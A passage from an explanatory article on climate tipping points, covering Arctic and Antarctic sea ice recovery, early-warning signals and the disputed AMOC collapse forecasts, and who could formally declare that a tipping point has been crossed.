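| Ted Scambos, US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) | 2012 | Gone by 2030, plus or minus a decade | Still open |

The 2016 figure, from Nature World News' *Alert Arctic sea ice cover second lowest recorded data shows* (2016), also shows that another version of Wadhams's forecast, with a 2016 deadline, was wrong.

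The forecasters had some reason to distrust the standard climate models. The IPCC's 2007 report gave ice-free summers by the end of the century as the worst case, and the ice then melted much faster than the models had projected. But extending the recent trend turned out to be a worse method. Payne (2012), in *Arguing over when the Arctic ocean will be ice-free might be missing*, inferred that Wadhams had extrapolated estimates of ice volume from a system called PIOMAS. Axel Schweiger, who worked on PIOMAS, objected to extrapolating because part of the recent loss could be natural variation.

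The failure of these forecasts doesn't by itself refute the tipping claim. Wadhams attributed the loss to "simply global warming", which could remove the ice without a tipping point. A system that had tipped might also take longer than a few years to lose its ice. To test Lindsay and Zhang's hypothesis, researchers had to work out whether lost ice would return.

### Why thin ice grows back

In winter, heat from the ocean escapes upward through the ice, and water freezes onto the underside. Thin ice insulates poorly, so it thickens quickly. If h is the thickness of the ice, a simple version of the growth rate is

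dh/dt = kΔT / (Lh)

Here k is how well ice conducts heat, ΔT is how much colder the top of the ice is than the bottom, and L is the heat that must escape to freeze a cubic metre of ice. Over a winter of length t, this gives

h² at the end = h² at the start + 2kΔTt/L

If the surface is 20°C colder than the base for six months, the last term is about 4 square metres. Open water then ends the winter under 2 metres of ice, while ice that began 2 metres thick reaches √8, or about 2.8 metres. A difference of 2 metres in autumn has shrunk to 0.8 metres by spring. (The calculation is illustrative and leaves out snow and heat arriving from the ocean below.)

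Eisenman and Wettlaufer (2008), in *Nonlinear threshold behavior during the loss of Arctic sea ice*, built a model to test whether the faster growth of thin ice or the ice–albedo feedback would be stronger. It represents the Arctic Ocean as a single column of ice, water and air through the seasons. They first ran it with the albedo feedback but without the faster growth of thin ice, and it tipped. The ocean could be frozen all year or open all year, but no stable state had ice in winter and open water in summer.

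Restoring the faster growth changed the result. When they added 20 watts of heat per square metre, the September ice disappeared smoothly. At 23 watts, the remaining winter ice vanished abruptly and irreversibly. The exact values depend on the model's settings, but the pattern was the same across a wide range of them.

Summer and winter ice behave differently in this model because they have different amounts of time to regrow. The albedo feedback is about equally strong in both cases, since the ocean receives similar amounts of sunlight when the ice is near its yearly maximum and its minimum. But thin ice has a long winter to regain thickness if the ocean opens only briefly in late summer, and much less time if the ocean freezes for only a short part of the year.

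The albedo feedback still had an effect before the winter ice disappeared. Once summers were ice-free, each extra watt of heating warmed the ocean more than before, but the change remained smooth and reversible. A feedback can therefore make a decline steeper without making it self-sustaining.

### What happens if all the ice disappears?

Tietsche, Notz and colleagues (2011), in *Recovery mechanisms of Arctic summer sea ice*, ran a much harsher test in a full model of the global atmosphere and ocean. On 1 July of a simulated year, they turned all the sea ice in the Northern Hemisphere into water, then let the model run freely. They chose July to make the albedo feedback as strong as possible, because the water would have refrozen at once if they had started earlier, and the sun would have had less time to warm it if they had started later. They repeated the experiment at 20-year intervals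 from 1980 to 2060, with three runs each time.

The ocean stayed largely free of ice until November, and its top 50 metres warmed by an average of 1.3°C. September ice cover then returned to normal for the period by the fifth year in the 1980 runs, the fourth in the 2000 runs and the second in the 2020 and 2040 runs.

In the 2020 runs, the open water absorbed about 25 extra watts of sunlight per square metre in summer. But without thick ice to insulate it, the ocean lost heat rapidly in autumn, and the extra loss peaked at almost 40 watts per square metre in November. That heat warmed the Arctic air, so more heat radiated to space and less flowed in from the south.

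The experiment resembles the test that Hill and colleagues later applied to Antarctic grounding lines. It shows that losing the ice in one summer doesn't make the loss permanent, but it doesn't show what happens after a long period of warming. To find that out, researchers have to warm a model and cool it again. *The reversibility of sea ice loss in a state-of-the-art climate model* (2011) reports an experiment that warmed a model until the Arctic was ice-free all year, then cooled it. Summer ice returned along the same path by which it had disappeared, with no hysteresis.

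*The future of ice sheets and sea ice* argues that sea ice could recover rapidly in a cooler climate, and that tipping points are more likely for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets.

### How the real ice behaved

Observations support the same conclusion. *The Trajectory Towards a Seasonally Ice-Free Arctic Ocean* finds that summer ice has declined in proportion to global warming, whereas a self-amplifying loss should have departed from that relationship. It also reports that the ice usually recovers somewhat in the summer after a large loss, with a correlation of about −0.5 between one year's change and the next.

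That number is what pure chance would produce. If each year's ice cover differs from a steady trend by a random amount, e, which has no effect on later years, then one year's change includes e₂ − e₁ and the next includes e₃ − e₂. The two changes share e₂ with opposite signs, which makes their correlation exactly −0.5. This suggests that a summer with unusually little ice had almost no effect on the next summer's ice cover.

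The decline has since slowed. *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years* (England, Polvani and colleagues, 2025) found no statistically significant fall in September ice area since 2005. Mongabay's *No new record low for Arctic sea ice loss in 2025* (2025) puts recent losses at roughly a fifth to a quarter of those in the peak period, 1993 to 2012. Mark England suspects that slow natural swings in the oceans caused the slowdown, because it appears in every month of the year. Linette Boisvert, a NASA scientist, points to increased cloud cover over the past decade.

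Climate models produce such pauses fairly often, even as greenhouse gases rise. *A surprising, but not unexpected, multi-decadal hiatus in Arctic sea ice decline* (Polvani, England and Screen, 2025) puts the chance of the pause lasting another five years at 50 percent, and another ten at roughly 30 percent. The latest minimum, on 12 September 2026, was 4.6 million square kilometres, which NASA's *Arctic Sea Ice Reaches 2026 Annual Minimum Extent* (2026) ranks as tied for tenth lowest. *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (Thoman, 2026) reports that this was still nearly 15 percent below the minimum of any year before 2007.

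The pause is hard to reconcile with a runaway loss of summer ice, but it doesn't rule out every kind of tipping, since a system that had jumped to a new state would also level off. Sumata, de Steur and colleagues (2023), in *Regime shift in Arctic Ocean sea ice thickness*, found a sudden change in 2007. The share of thick, deformed ice leaving the Arctic through the Fram Strait, east of Greenland, fell by half and had not recovered. They attribute this to ice spending less time in the Arctic, which gives it less chance to pile up and thicken.

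ICCI's *Arctic Sea Ice Crossed Major Threshold of Loss in 2007* describes this finding as "an essentially irreversible threshold". The paper's abstract reports only that the thick ice has not recovered "to date". The Arctic has not cooled since 2007, so nobody has seen whether the thick ice would recover if it did. A few researchers still take the tipping hypothesis seriously. *The step-like evolution of Arctic open water* argues that the ice may already have passed critical points, but leaves testing the mechanism to future modelling.

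Lindsay and Zhang were right that thin ice and wide stretches of open water in summer could become normal. Later research has given less support to their explanation that the ice was now driving its own decline. *Stochastic resilience of Arctic sea ice* describes a substantial body of research in which summer ice responds roughly in proportion to warming. Ice-free summers are still likely. The IPCC's 2021 assessment, as quoted in *Is there a Pause in the Decline of Arctic Sea Ice Extent?* (2025), projects the first practically ice-free September before 2050 in every emissions scenario.

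Whether winter ice has a tipping point is less settled. Eisenman and Wettlaufer's simple model tips when the winter ice disappears, but the warming-and-cooling experiment showed no threshold for winter ice either, only a slower recovery because the ocean took time to cool. *Abrupt Climate Change in an Oscillating World* notes that in comprehensive models the loss is reversible, but winter ice can be very sensitive to warming. An abrupt loss that reinforced itself could still count as tipping under the Paris workshop's definition, even if it were reversible.

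Arctic winter sea ice is shrinking but far from gone. NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice record low maximum strikes again* (2026) reports a maximum of 14.29 million square kilometres in March 2026, statistically tied with 2025 for the lowest on record.

In 2005 Arctic sea ice was declining steeply and subject to a real feedback, but these facts could not show that the loss was irreversible. Evidence about recovery was missing, as it still is for many coral reefs. The ice is not safe just because it lacks a tipping point. In Tietsche's main simulation, which removed no ice artificially, warming alone typically left the Arctic Ocean ice-free by the end of summer from 2070 onward.

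### Has Antarctic sea ice shifted?

Researchers are now having the same argument about Antarctic sea ice, which has dropped since 2016. Some call this a regime shift, meaning that the ice has settled at a lower typical level. The winter maximum of 2025 was 17.31 million square kilometres, 8 percent below the 1993–2010 average and the third lowest on record, according to Mercator Ocean's *Sea Ice Bulletin* (2025).

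Boisvert and Walt Meier of NSIDC remain cautious about calling the change a long-term trend. No land surrounds Antarctic sea ice, so winds can move it freely and its extent varies greatly from year to year. In August 2026, its extent fell by about 300,000 square kilometres in six days, apparently because the weather pushed thin ice together at the outer edge.

More years of low ice would strengthen the case for a regime shift but wouldn't establish a tipping point, because a warmer ocean could keep the ice low without any feedback from the ice itself. Researchers could test for a tipping point in a model that reproduces the recent drop, by removing the ice or cooling the climate and checking whether the ice returns. The 2011 warming-and-cooling experiment found no threshold for Antarctic ice, but it predates the drop by five years.

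## Can a crossing be confirmed while it is happening?

Researchers usually can't confirm a crossing while it is happening with present methods. They can look for signs that a system is nearing its tipping point, but these signs are prone to false alarms and don't show whether the system has already crossed. Irreversibility is even harder to confirm because it depends on what would happen if the warming were reversed. The AMOC, the overturning circulation of the Atlantic, illustrates these limits. Two researchers have estimated a date for its collapse, and the 2025 Exeter report raises the possibility that it has already passed a tipping point.

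### Slower recovery as a warning

*Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* explains that a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the two-state model from earlier, dx/dt = x − x³ + p, a small displacement from the lower resting state shrinks at a rate of 3x² − 1. That rate is 2 when the pressure p is zero, 0.86 at p = 0.3, 0.19 at p = 0.38 and zero at the threshold.

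Nobody can give the Atlantic a push and time its recovery, but the weather disturbs it constantly. If recovery is slow, much of one year's disturbance is still there the next year, so successive measurements become more alike. For a system that hovers around a resting state,

correlation between successive values = e^(−αΔt)

variance = σ² / 2α

Here α is the recovery rate, Δt is the time between measurements and σ is the strength of the random disturbances. With annual data, a recovery rate of 0.5 per year gives a correlation of 0.61, and a rate of 0.1 gives 0.90. The same slowdown makes the variance five times as large. Rising correlation and rising variance are the two standard early-warning signals.

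Both signals concern the approach to a threshold. The formulas assume the system has a resting state to return to, but it no longer has one once it has crossed. Because a system just past its threshold barely moves at first, its record may look much like that of a sluggish system that hasn't crossed.

The signals also require long records, because a slow system provides few independent observations. If successive measurements have correlation ρ, n of them give as much information about the system's average state as about n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. A century of annual data contains the equivalent of about 24 independent values at a recovery rate of 0.5, but only 5 at a rate of 0.1. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years' warning of a collapse in a climate model, but only after about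 550 years of monitoring. Continuous measurements of the real AMOC began in 2004.

### A warning from Greenland

Ice cores offer a longer record. Boers and Rypdal (2021), in *Critical slowing down suggests that the western Greenland Ice Sheet...*, used them to reconstruct 150 years of melting. According to the American Physical Society, the study found signs of slowing recovery in Jakobshavn, Greenland's fastest-melting ice basin.

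The result is a reason to worry about western Greenland, but it doesn't apply to the whole ice sheet. *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* notes that ice loss has accelerated differently in different basins. The simple model behind the analysis has its own threshold, which isn't an estimate of the real one and can't be used to predict when the real one will be crossed.

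### A date for the end of the AMOC

In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) did estimate a date for the collapse. As a stand-in for the strength of the circulation (AMOC), they used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in the subpolar gyre, a region of the North Atlantic that the AMOC helps to warm. To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the rise in global average sea surface temperature.

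They calculated the variance and correlation in 50-year windows and found that both had been above their earlier natural range since about 1970. They then fitted this equation to the record:

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ) dt + σ dB

X is the strength of the circulation, and λ is the pressure, which starts below zero and reaches zero at the threshold. A and m are constants, and the last term adds random disturbances. Without the random term, this is the earlier equation for a system near its threshold, turned upside down. The Ditlevsens assumed that λ had risen in a straight line since 1924 and would keep doing so. In the best fit, λ reaches the threshold in 2065, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2037 to 2109. A second method gave 2057.

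These are the corrected figures. The originally published interval began in 2025. Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* reported that the AMOC could shut down "as early as 2025 and no later than 2095", although a 95 percent interval doesn't set a latest possible date. The Ditlevsens later found two errors in their code and documented them in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024), and the journal published an *Author Correction* (2025).

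A bigger problem is that their equation always contains a threshold, so the fit assumes the threshold it is supposed to detect. Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, replaced it with a cubic equation that allows tipping but doesn't require it. (Niklas Boers also co-wrote the Greenland study.) The cubic equation fitted the record at least as well, and its best fit showed the AMOC weakening smoothly without tipping.

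They then used this version without tipping to generate 1,000 artificial records and applied the Ditlevsens' method to them. The estimated dates clustered around the middle of the century, even though none of the simulated circulations tipped. Morr and colleagues recount that Ben-Yami and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2024, showing that the method can produce a tipping date even for a linear system, which has no tipping point, if the pressure and the random disturbances change in certain ways.

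The temperature record is another problem. Morr and colleagues found that the Ditlevsens had left out a step in weighting the data by area and had included places with sea ice, where the water stays at its freezing point and its temperature indicates little about the AMOC. After correction, the record no longer passed the Ditlevsens' first test, which checks for raised variance and correlation. Measurements have also covered the ocean unevenly since 1870, and changes in coverage can make the record seem more or less variable than the ocean was.

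| Analysis | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, preprint, April 2023 | 2057 | 2034–2128 |
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, corrected paper | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| The same, subtracting global warming once instead of twice | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Morr and colleagues, Bayesian version | 2122 | 2055–2512 |
| Morr and colleagues, without a penalty on small values of A, original code | – | 2042–2834 |
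| The same, improved code | – | 2042–5108 |
| Morr and colleagues, cubic equation | No tipping | – |

The third row matters because Morr and colleagues have a good argument for subtracting global warming only once. Pacific waters at a similar latitude have warmed about as fast as the global ocean surface, not twice as fast.

None of this means the AMOC is safe. Morr and colleagues accept that it might tip and may already have lost some stability. The Ditlevsens acknowledged that their result depends on the model being approximately correct, and argued that people shouldn't ignore a warning about something so important. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't justify their "high confidence" in a date.

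### What a warning is worth

Suppose 10 percent of systems are close to tipping, and a test gives a warning for 80 percent of those but also for 20 percent of the others. Among 1,000 systems, it gives correct warnings for 80 of the 100 that are close and false alarms for 180 of the other 900. A warning therefore raises the probability that a system is close to tipping from 10 percent to 31 percent (80 of 260), which means that most systems with a warning are not close.

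The share of warnings that are right depends heavily on the starting probability that a system is close to tipping. If half of all systems were close, 80 percent of the warnings would be right. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large review of field data that rarely detected threshold responses in ecosystems. This is some reason to start with a low probability. But long, reliable records are scarce, so researchers may have missed some thresholds.

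The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. According to the variance formula, stronger random disturbances raise the variance even if recovery has not slowed, which can cause a false alarm. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signals but never tip. In financial markets, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* found that variability rose before every known crash, but also rose strongly seven times without a crash following.

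The usual warning signals do not always appear before a collapse. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed that even fairly simple model ecosystems can collapse without them. *Decadal-scale onset and termination of Antarctic ice-mass loss during the last deglaciation* found none before most of the abrupt ice losses it examined from the end of the last ice age, though the sediment records may have been too coarse or too noisy to preserve them.

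These error rates are hard to measure because researchers often test the signals on cases whose outcome they already know. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* points out that conservation managers have to judge populations whose fate is still unknown. Studying only populations that collapsed makes the signals look more reliable than they are, because a run of bad years can wipe out a population that has no tipping point and can also look like slowing recovery.

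A second warning, independent of the first, would raise the probability in the example above from 31 to 64 percent. But variance and correlation calculated from the same temperature record share that record's errors, so a rise in both should count for less than two independent warnings.

### Has the AMOC already passed a tipping point?

The University of Exeter report's chapter on the Atlantic includes the key message that "we cannot exclude that an AMOC tipping point may already have been passed". It attributes this to the short observational record and biases in climate models. The statement gives no probability, and the same gaps in knowledge would make it equally hard to exclude that the AMOC is far from any tipping point.

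Direct measurements show the AMOC weakening since 2004, but the trend is only marginally significant and may partly reflect natural swings. For earlier decades, researchers rely on indirect evidence and disagree about whether the AMOC weakened at all. Some estimate a decline of up to 15 percent. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) presents evidence against any decline, while *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports the warning that the AMOC is nearing a tipping point.

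Even a clear decline wouldn't prove that the AMOC had tipped. The latest generation of climate models projects that it will weaken by 3 to 72 percent by the end of this century. Under very high emissions, it nearly collapses in some models and shows early signs of recovery by 2300 in others. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) similarly argues that simulated collapses may be temporary responses to strong pressure rather than moves to another stable state.

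Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in the physics of the circulation. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse and found that the amount of fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic reaches a minimum beforehand. Reconstructions of the present ocean suggest that the real AMOC is heading the same way. The Exeter researchers consider the measurement record too short to give a reliable date and add that the study didn't account for changes at the sea surface caused by global warming.

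A later simulation produced a sign that would be easier to see. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (2026), van Westen and Dijkstra report that the simulated Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the simulated AMOC collapsed. Satellites have recorded a northward trend in the real Gulf Stream since 1993. A similar jump there would be strong evidence of danger if other models confirmed the link, but it would still only indicate that a crossing was approaching.

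Comparing today's warming with an estimated threshold can't confirm a crossing either. The AMOC's threshold is currently estimated at 4°C, with a range of 1.4 to 8°C, so today's warming is at the very bottom of the range. But *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) found that the threshold depends on the speed of warming. In the study's model, the AMOC remained stable up to 5.5°C when carbon dioxide rose slowly, by half a part per million a year, but collapsed at about 2°C when it rose faster.

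Other evidence makes a complete collapse look less likely. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) exposed the AMOC to extreme conditions in 34 climate models. It weakened but never shut down completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. But a greatly weakened AMOC could still count as having tipped. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment also found no abrupt collapse this century in the latest models, but it was less confident than before, as *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes. The Exeter researchers suspect that the models make the AMOC too stable.

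To confirm that the AMOC has crossed a tipping point, researchers would need models that reproduce its measured strength and the saltiness of the Atlantic. They could then hold greenhouse gases at present levels and simulate several centuries, as Reese's team did for Antarctica. If the AMOC collapsed in nearly all the models, that would be good reason to think it was committed to collapse under present conditions. If it weakened and then stabilized, a crossing would be much less likely.

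Continued measurement would help show which models to trust. If each year varied independently, doubling the record from 22 to 44 years would cut the uncertainty in the trend to about a third of its current value. But neighbouring years aren't independent, especially near a threshold, so the improvement would be smaller. A sustained recovery of the AMOC while the world kept warming would be strong evidence against the claim.

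Measurements may not confirm a crossing in time. The Exeter chapter gives the duration of an AMOC collapse as one to five decades in one passage and five to ten in another. If it takes a century, the AMOC could be collapsing for decades before anyone could distinguish the collapse from an ordinary decline.

### What would happen if the pressure were removed?

Even a confirmed crossing wouldn't show that the loss was irreversible. That depends on how the ocean would behave if conditions were different, and thermometers and current meters only measure it under today's conditions. Researchers therefore have to rely on models or past climates, unless someone removes the pressure on the ocean.

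Models disagree about whether the AMOC recovers after greenhouse gases stop rising. Until researchers know why, they can call its loss irreversible only in a particular model. Arctic sea ice was an easier case because several quite different model experiments agreed that summer ice would return.

The past offers some evidence that the AMOC can recover. A large weakening may explain the Younger Dryas, a cold spell that lasted from about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago. If so, the circulation recovered, but people living through those 1,200 years would have had good reason to call the loss permanent. The climate was also very different then, with large ice sheets still melting, so that recovery doesn't show what would be needed for one now.

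The most direct test would be to remove the pressure. On coral reefs, people can do part of this test by stopping overfishing or pollution on some reefs and comparing them with others. There is only one AMOC, so no such comparison is possible, and the pressure on it includes meltwater as well as heat. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) links the AMOC to a simple model of the Greenland ice sheet, in which the ice loses its stable state at 1.52°C of warming and melts on a timescale of 470 years. The faster the ice melts, the more fresh water reaches the AMOC. Cooling the air would not remove all the pressure at once, because a shrinking ice sheet could keep adding fresh water.

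The test could also only disprove irreversibility, which it would do if the AMOC recovered after the world cooled. If the AMOC didn't recover, this would show only that it couldn't recover with that much cooling in the time observed. A very slow recovery would at first look the same as no recovery.

People sometimes call a loss irreversible because they don't expect anyone to reverse it. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Parts of Greenland may be on the verge of tipping*, Boers says that temperatures would have to fall considerably towards pre-industrial levels for the ice sheet to regain its former height. He concludes that current and near-future ice loss is "practically" irreversible. The temperature requirement comes from knowledge of the ice's feedbacks, but the conclusion also depends on a judgement about how much cooling people will achieve. His early-warning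 signals can't establish the requirement or the conclusion.

### Waiting too long, or speaking too soon

If proof arrives only after the damage is done, people have to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose p is the probability that a system has crossed. Let L be the cost of staying silent if it has, and F the cost of declaring a crossing if it hasn't. Declaring is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

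p > F / (F + L)

At 31 percent, the probability in the earlier example, a declaration would be worthwhile if staying silent about a real crossing did more than 2.25 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is easy to believe for the collapse of an ocean current, but both harms are hard to estimate. The value of a warning depends on how much time it gives people to act, and *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise* notes that researchers don't yet know how well they can estimate the time between a warning sign and the crossing. A false alarm can lead governments to pay for the wrong defences, and it can make people less likely to believe the next warning.

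The costs also depend on what people do in response. The Exeter researchers recommend keeping the Atlantic instruments running and revising Europe's plans for adapting to climate change. These steps are cheap compared with being unprepared. If being unprepared cost 20 times as much as preparing needlessly, preparing would make sense whenever the probability of a crossing was above 5 percent. A statement that nobody can rule out a crossing may be enough to justify such steps, but rebuilding ports or moving farms would require a better estimate of the probability.

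Declaring a loss irreversible requires more caution than declaring a tipping point crossed, because people who wrongly believe a loss is irreversible may stop trying to prevent it and lose a system they could have saved. If they wrongly believe only that the system has crossed its tipping point, they may cut emissions faster than that system required, but the cuts would still limit other damage.

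## Who can declare a crossing, and by what rules?

Anyone can declare a climate tipping point crossed, because no organisation appears to have a formal procedure for doing so. University of Exeter researchers, a UN advisory board and scientists working with the IPCC have all commented on whether systems are crossing tipping points, but none seems to have set out beforehand what someone would have to measure, for how long, and who would decide. Conservationists have written rules for declaring a species extinct or an ecosystem collapsed, and their experience suggests what rules for tipping points would need.

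### A university report with 160 authors

The University of Exeter report is a university publication, not the finding of an official body. Its authority comes from its 160 authors, from 87 institutions in 23 countries, and its 20 editors, led by Tim Lenton. Outside funders paid for the work, and a disclaimer states that the views are the authors' own, not those of their employers or funders.

Bangor University's catalogue lists *The Global Tipping Points Report 2025* as peer-reviewed, and the report names its reviewers. *Governance of Earth system tipping points* (Milkoreit and Willcock, 2025) lists 14 authors and four reviewers for its opening chapter. That is more open than the anonymous review at most journals. But Milkoreit and Willcock edited the section and co-wrote the chapter, so they probably weighed the reviewers' comments on their own work, whereas a journal editor normally has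 no stake in the paper.

The same people helped set the thresholds. David Armstrong McKay, who led the 2022 review of thresholds, co-led the section on tipping risks. Paul Pearce-Kelly, who defended the 1.2°C figure for reefs, was another of the editors. Few people know the subject better, but an outside panel would have made the coral declaration more convincing.

The report is also an appeal to governments. The president-designate of COP30, the UN climate summit of November 2025, wrote the foreword, and the key messages include a call for leaders at the summit to "act now". A communications firm helped publicise it. The people who judged the evidence were therefore also campaigning for a response, though this doesn't make their judgement about reefs wrong.

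Milkoreit and Willcock's chapter divides tipping into three phases: pre-tipping, reorganisation and stabilisation. Under this scheme, governments should try to prevent tipping only in the first phase, and after that should concentrate on coping with the effects. They would need to know when a system had entered a new phase, but the scheme doesn't assign that decision to anyone. The chapter also describes a system as committed to irreversible change once it has been past its tipping point "for a certain amount of time", but doesn't specify how long.

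### A UN brief with a bracket in it

In June 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published *Earth System Tipping Points*, part of a regular series of briefs. Board members choose the subjects on the Secretary-General's advice, then consult outside experts and the scientific institutions that support the Board. This procedure for writing briefs includes no test of whether a system has tipped.

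According to the summary by United Nations University, there is growing evidence that several systems, including polar ice sheets, warm-water reefs, the Amazon and deep-ocean circulation, are at increasing risk of reaching "(or have already begun crossing)" tipping points. The words in brackets could apply to all of these systems or only to the reefs. If they apply to the Amazon, the claim is much stronger than that of the Exeter researchers, who describe the forest as at risk of dieback below 2°C of warming.

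The brief isn't independent confirmation of the Exeter report, because the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research helped produce the brief and four of the report's editors list the institute as an affiliation. For further reading, United Nations University recommends the 2022 review, the Exeter project's website and a Potsdam page.

A claim can also become stronger when one organisation repeats another's findings. The Potsdam Institute's *New UN brief highlights governance challenge of Earth system tipping points* (2026) cites the Exeter report as concluding that warming has "likely exceeded the estimated tipping-point range" for tropical reefs. The Exeter report puts warming above the central estimate but still within the range. With written rules, someone could have checked the sentence against them before publishing it.

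### How the IPCC would do it

The IPCC comes closest to an official voice on climate science, and its authors have to rate their certainty on two scales. *Confidence* ranges from very low to very high and describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. *Likelihood* is a probability, where "likely" means at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "virtually certain" at least 99 percent.

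People often confuse the two. Hegerl, Liddy and colleagues, in *High Impact events and tipping dynamics*, draft slides for a separate assessment, use the confidence scale for the AMOC. They have high confidence that it will weaken and medium confidence that it will not collapse. "Medium confidence" doesn't mean that the chance of collapse is about a half. It means that the evidence against a collapse is moderately good. (The slide also says "beyond 21st century", which leaves it unclear what period the judgement covers.)

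These terms would make a declaration more informative. In "It is likely that reefs have crossed their tipping point", for example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent. Whoever makes the declaration would still have to say which of the five meanings of "crossed" they intend.

IPCC reports then go through several rounds of review, first by experts and then by experts and governments together. Finally, governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, while the scientists check that each change still fits the underlying chapters. Governments accept the full chapters without rewriting them line by line. A chapter could therefore declare a crossing, and governments could soften that statement or leave it out of the summary. If it stayed in the summary, governments would find it hard to dismiss because they had agreed to it.

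The Seventh Assessment, now in preparation, will be the first with a chapter devoted to tipping points. Several countries had asked for a whole special report on them. Instead, after "extensive debate and negotiation", according to *Insights from Climate Tipping Point Science* (Stocker, Belcher and colleagues, 2026), they got chapter 8 of the volume on physical science. The chapter's title lists tipping points alongside abrupt changes, critical thresholds and "low-likelihood high-impact events". Stocker and his co-authors admit that the title is unwieldy and see its many terms as a sign of the field's confusion.

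The chapter will bring together what scientists know about each system and how sure they are. It could include a judgement that a system has crossed its tipping point, but the published plans neither require one nor set a standard for it. The IPCC is also slow. Its authors first met in December 2025, almost two months after the Exeter declaration. An assessment takes years, which is tolerable for an ice sheet but too slow for a reef that can bleach and die between two drafts.

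### Why scientists met in Paris

The Paris workshop of November 2025, which proposed the new definition of a tipping system, took place the week before that first meeting. According to the WCRP and IPCC proceedings, its organisers were worried about inconsistent terms and "emotive communication narratives" that had confused people and made some stop listening. Hegerl, in *Assessment paper on high impact climate events, tipping points*, describes researchers as split over how strong the evidence is and how much to worry, citing the Exeter report as an example of one side and a critical paper by Robert Kopp and colleagues as an example of the other. Jones, Hegglin and colleagues, including Lenton, had already argued that a formal assessment was needed to reconcile such views.

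The 73 participants agreed that no single kind of evidence is enough to identify a tipping point. They asked for independent lines of evidence from measurements, past climates and models of differing complexity, and for better ways to recognise false alarms. They also warned against relying on the average of many models. If one model in ten tips and the other nine don't, the average shows only a slightly larger change, which hides the collapse. It is better to look at the simulations separately and ask why some tipped.

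They advised scientists to explain what they know, what is less certain and what people are doing about it, and to correct misunderstandings about thresholds and timescales. In one discussion, participants asked for clarity about which changes can still be avoided. They also wanted to drop the label "low-likelihood" for events of unknown likelihood, because it suggests that someone has estimated the odds and found them small.

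On the first afternoon, small groups of scientists listed what they agreed and disagreed about. The summary lists "Tropical coral reef bleaching is the first tipping point" under the strongest agreement, and "How close are we to tipping points?" under the greatest controversy and uncertainty. The first entry is loosely worded, since corals often recover from bleaching. Even so, the two entries suggest that the scientists found it easier to agree on which system would tip first than on how close any system is to tipping now.

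Stocker, who spoke at the workshop, later wrote with his colleagues that researchers lack consensus on the warming levels at which tipping points might be reached. This is a serious obstacle to any declaration based on a temperature. They were also more cautious about corals than Exeter, writing that stressed reefs "may have already" crossed a threshold "in some regions".

According to its disclaimer, the *WCRP / IPCC Co-sponsored Workshop Report* (2026) reflects only the participants' views, and the IPCC has neither reviewed nor endorsed it. The IPCC lists it under supporting material on its website.

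### An assessment still on its way

The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) is also preparing an assessment, with eight chapters and more than 75 authors. Gabriele Hegerl, who leads the assessment, said at the Paris workshop that she expected to finish it around the middle of 2026. WCRP announced that it would be published in 2026, and Stocker and colleagues, in an article published in July, expected publication late in the year. The plan is to submit it as a single review paper to *Reviews of Geophysics*, which would peer-review it.

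It may help settle how strong the evidence is, but it probably won't supply rules for declaring a crossing. Hannah Liddy, who leads the chapter on definitions, told the workshop that the aim was not to estimate the level of global warming at which each system would tip. The draft lists traits that identify a tipping system, such as self-reinforcing feedbacks and effective irreversibility, but a system can have all of these and still be far from its threshold.

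The IPCC chapter will not be a wholly separate check on it either, because Hegerl, Ricarda Winkelmann and Anastasia Romanou are authors of both. Workshop participants stressed that the IPCC would still have to make its own assessment.

### When is a species extinct?

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. It lists a species as Extinct on its Red List of threatened species when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". Researchers can presume this only after exhaustive surveys have found none throughout the species' historic range, in known and expected habitat and at the right times of day and year. The surveys must also last long enough to suit the species' life cycle. A few weeks might be enough for an insect that flies every summer, but not for a plant whose seeds lie dormant for years.

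Even these rules produce mistakes. Rats that came ashore from a grounded ship in 1918 wiped out the stick insects on Lord Howe Island, off Australia, and the species was recorded as extinct. In 2001, researchers found a few survivors under a bush on a sea stack about 20 kilometres away. The species is now listed as Critically Endangered.

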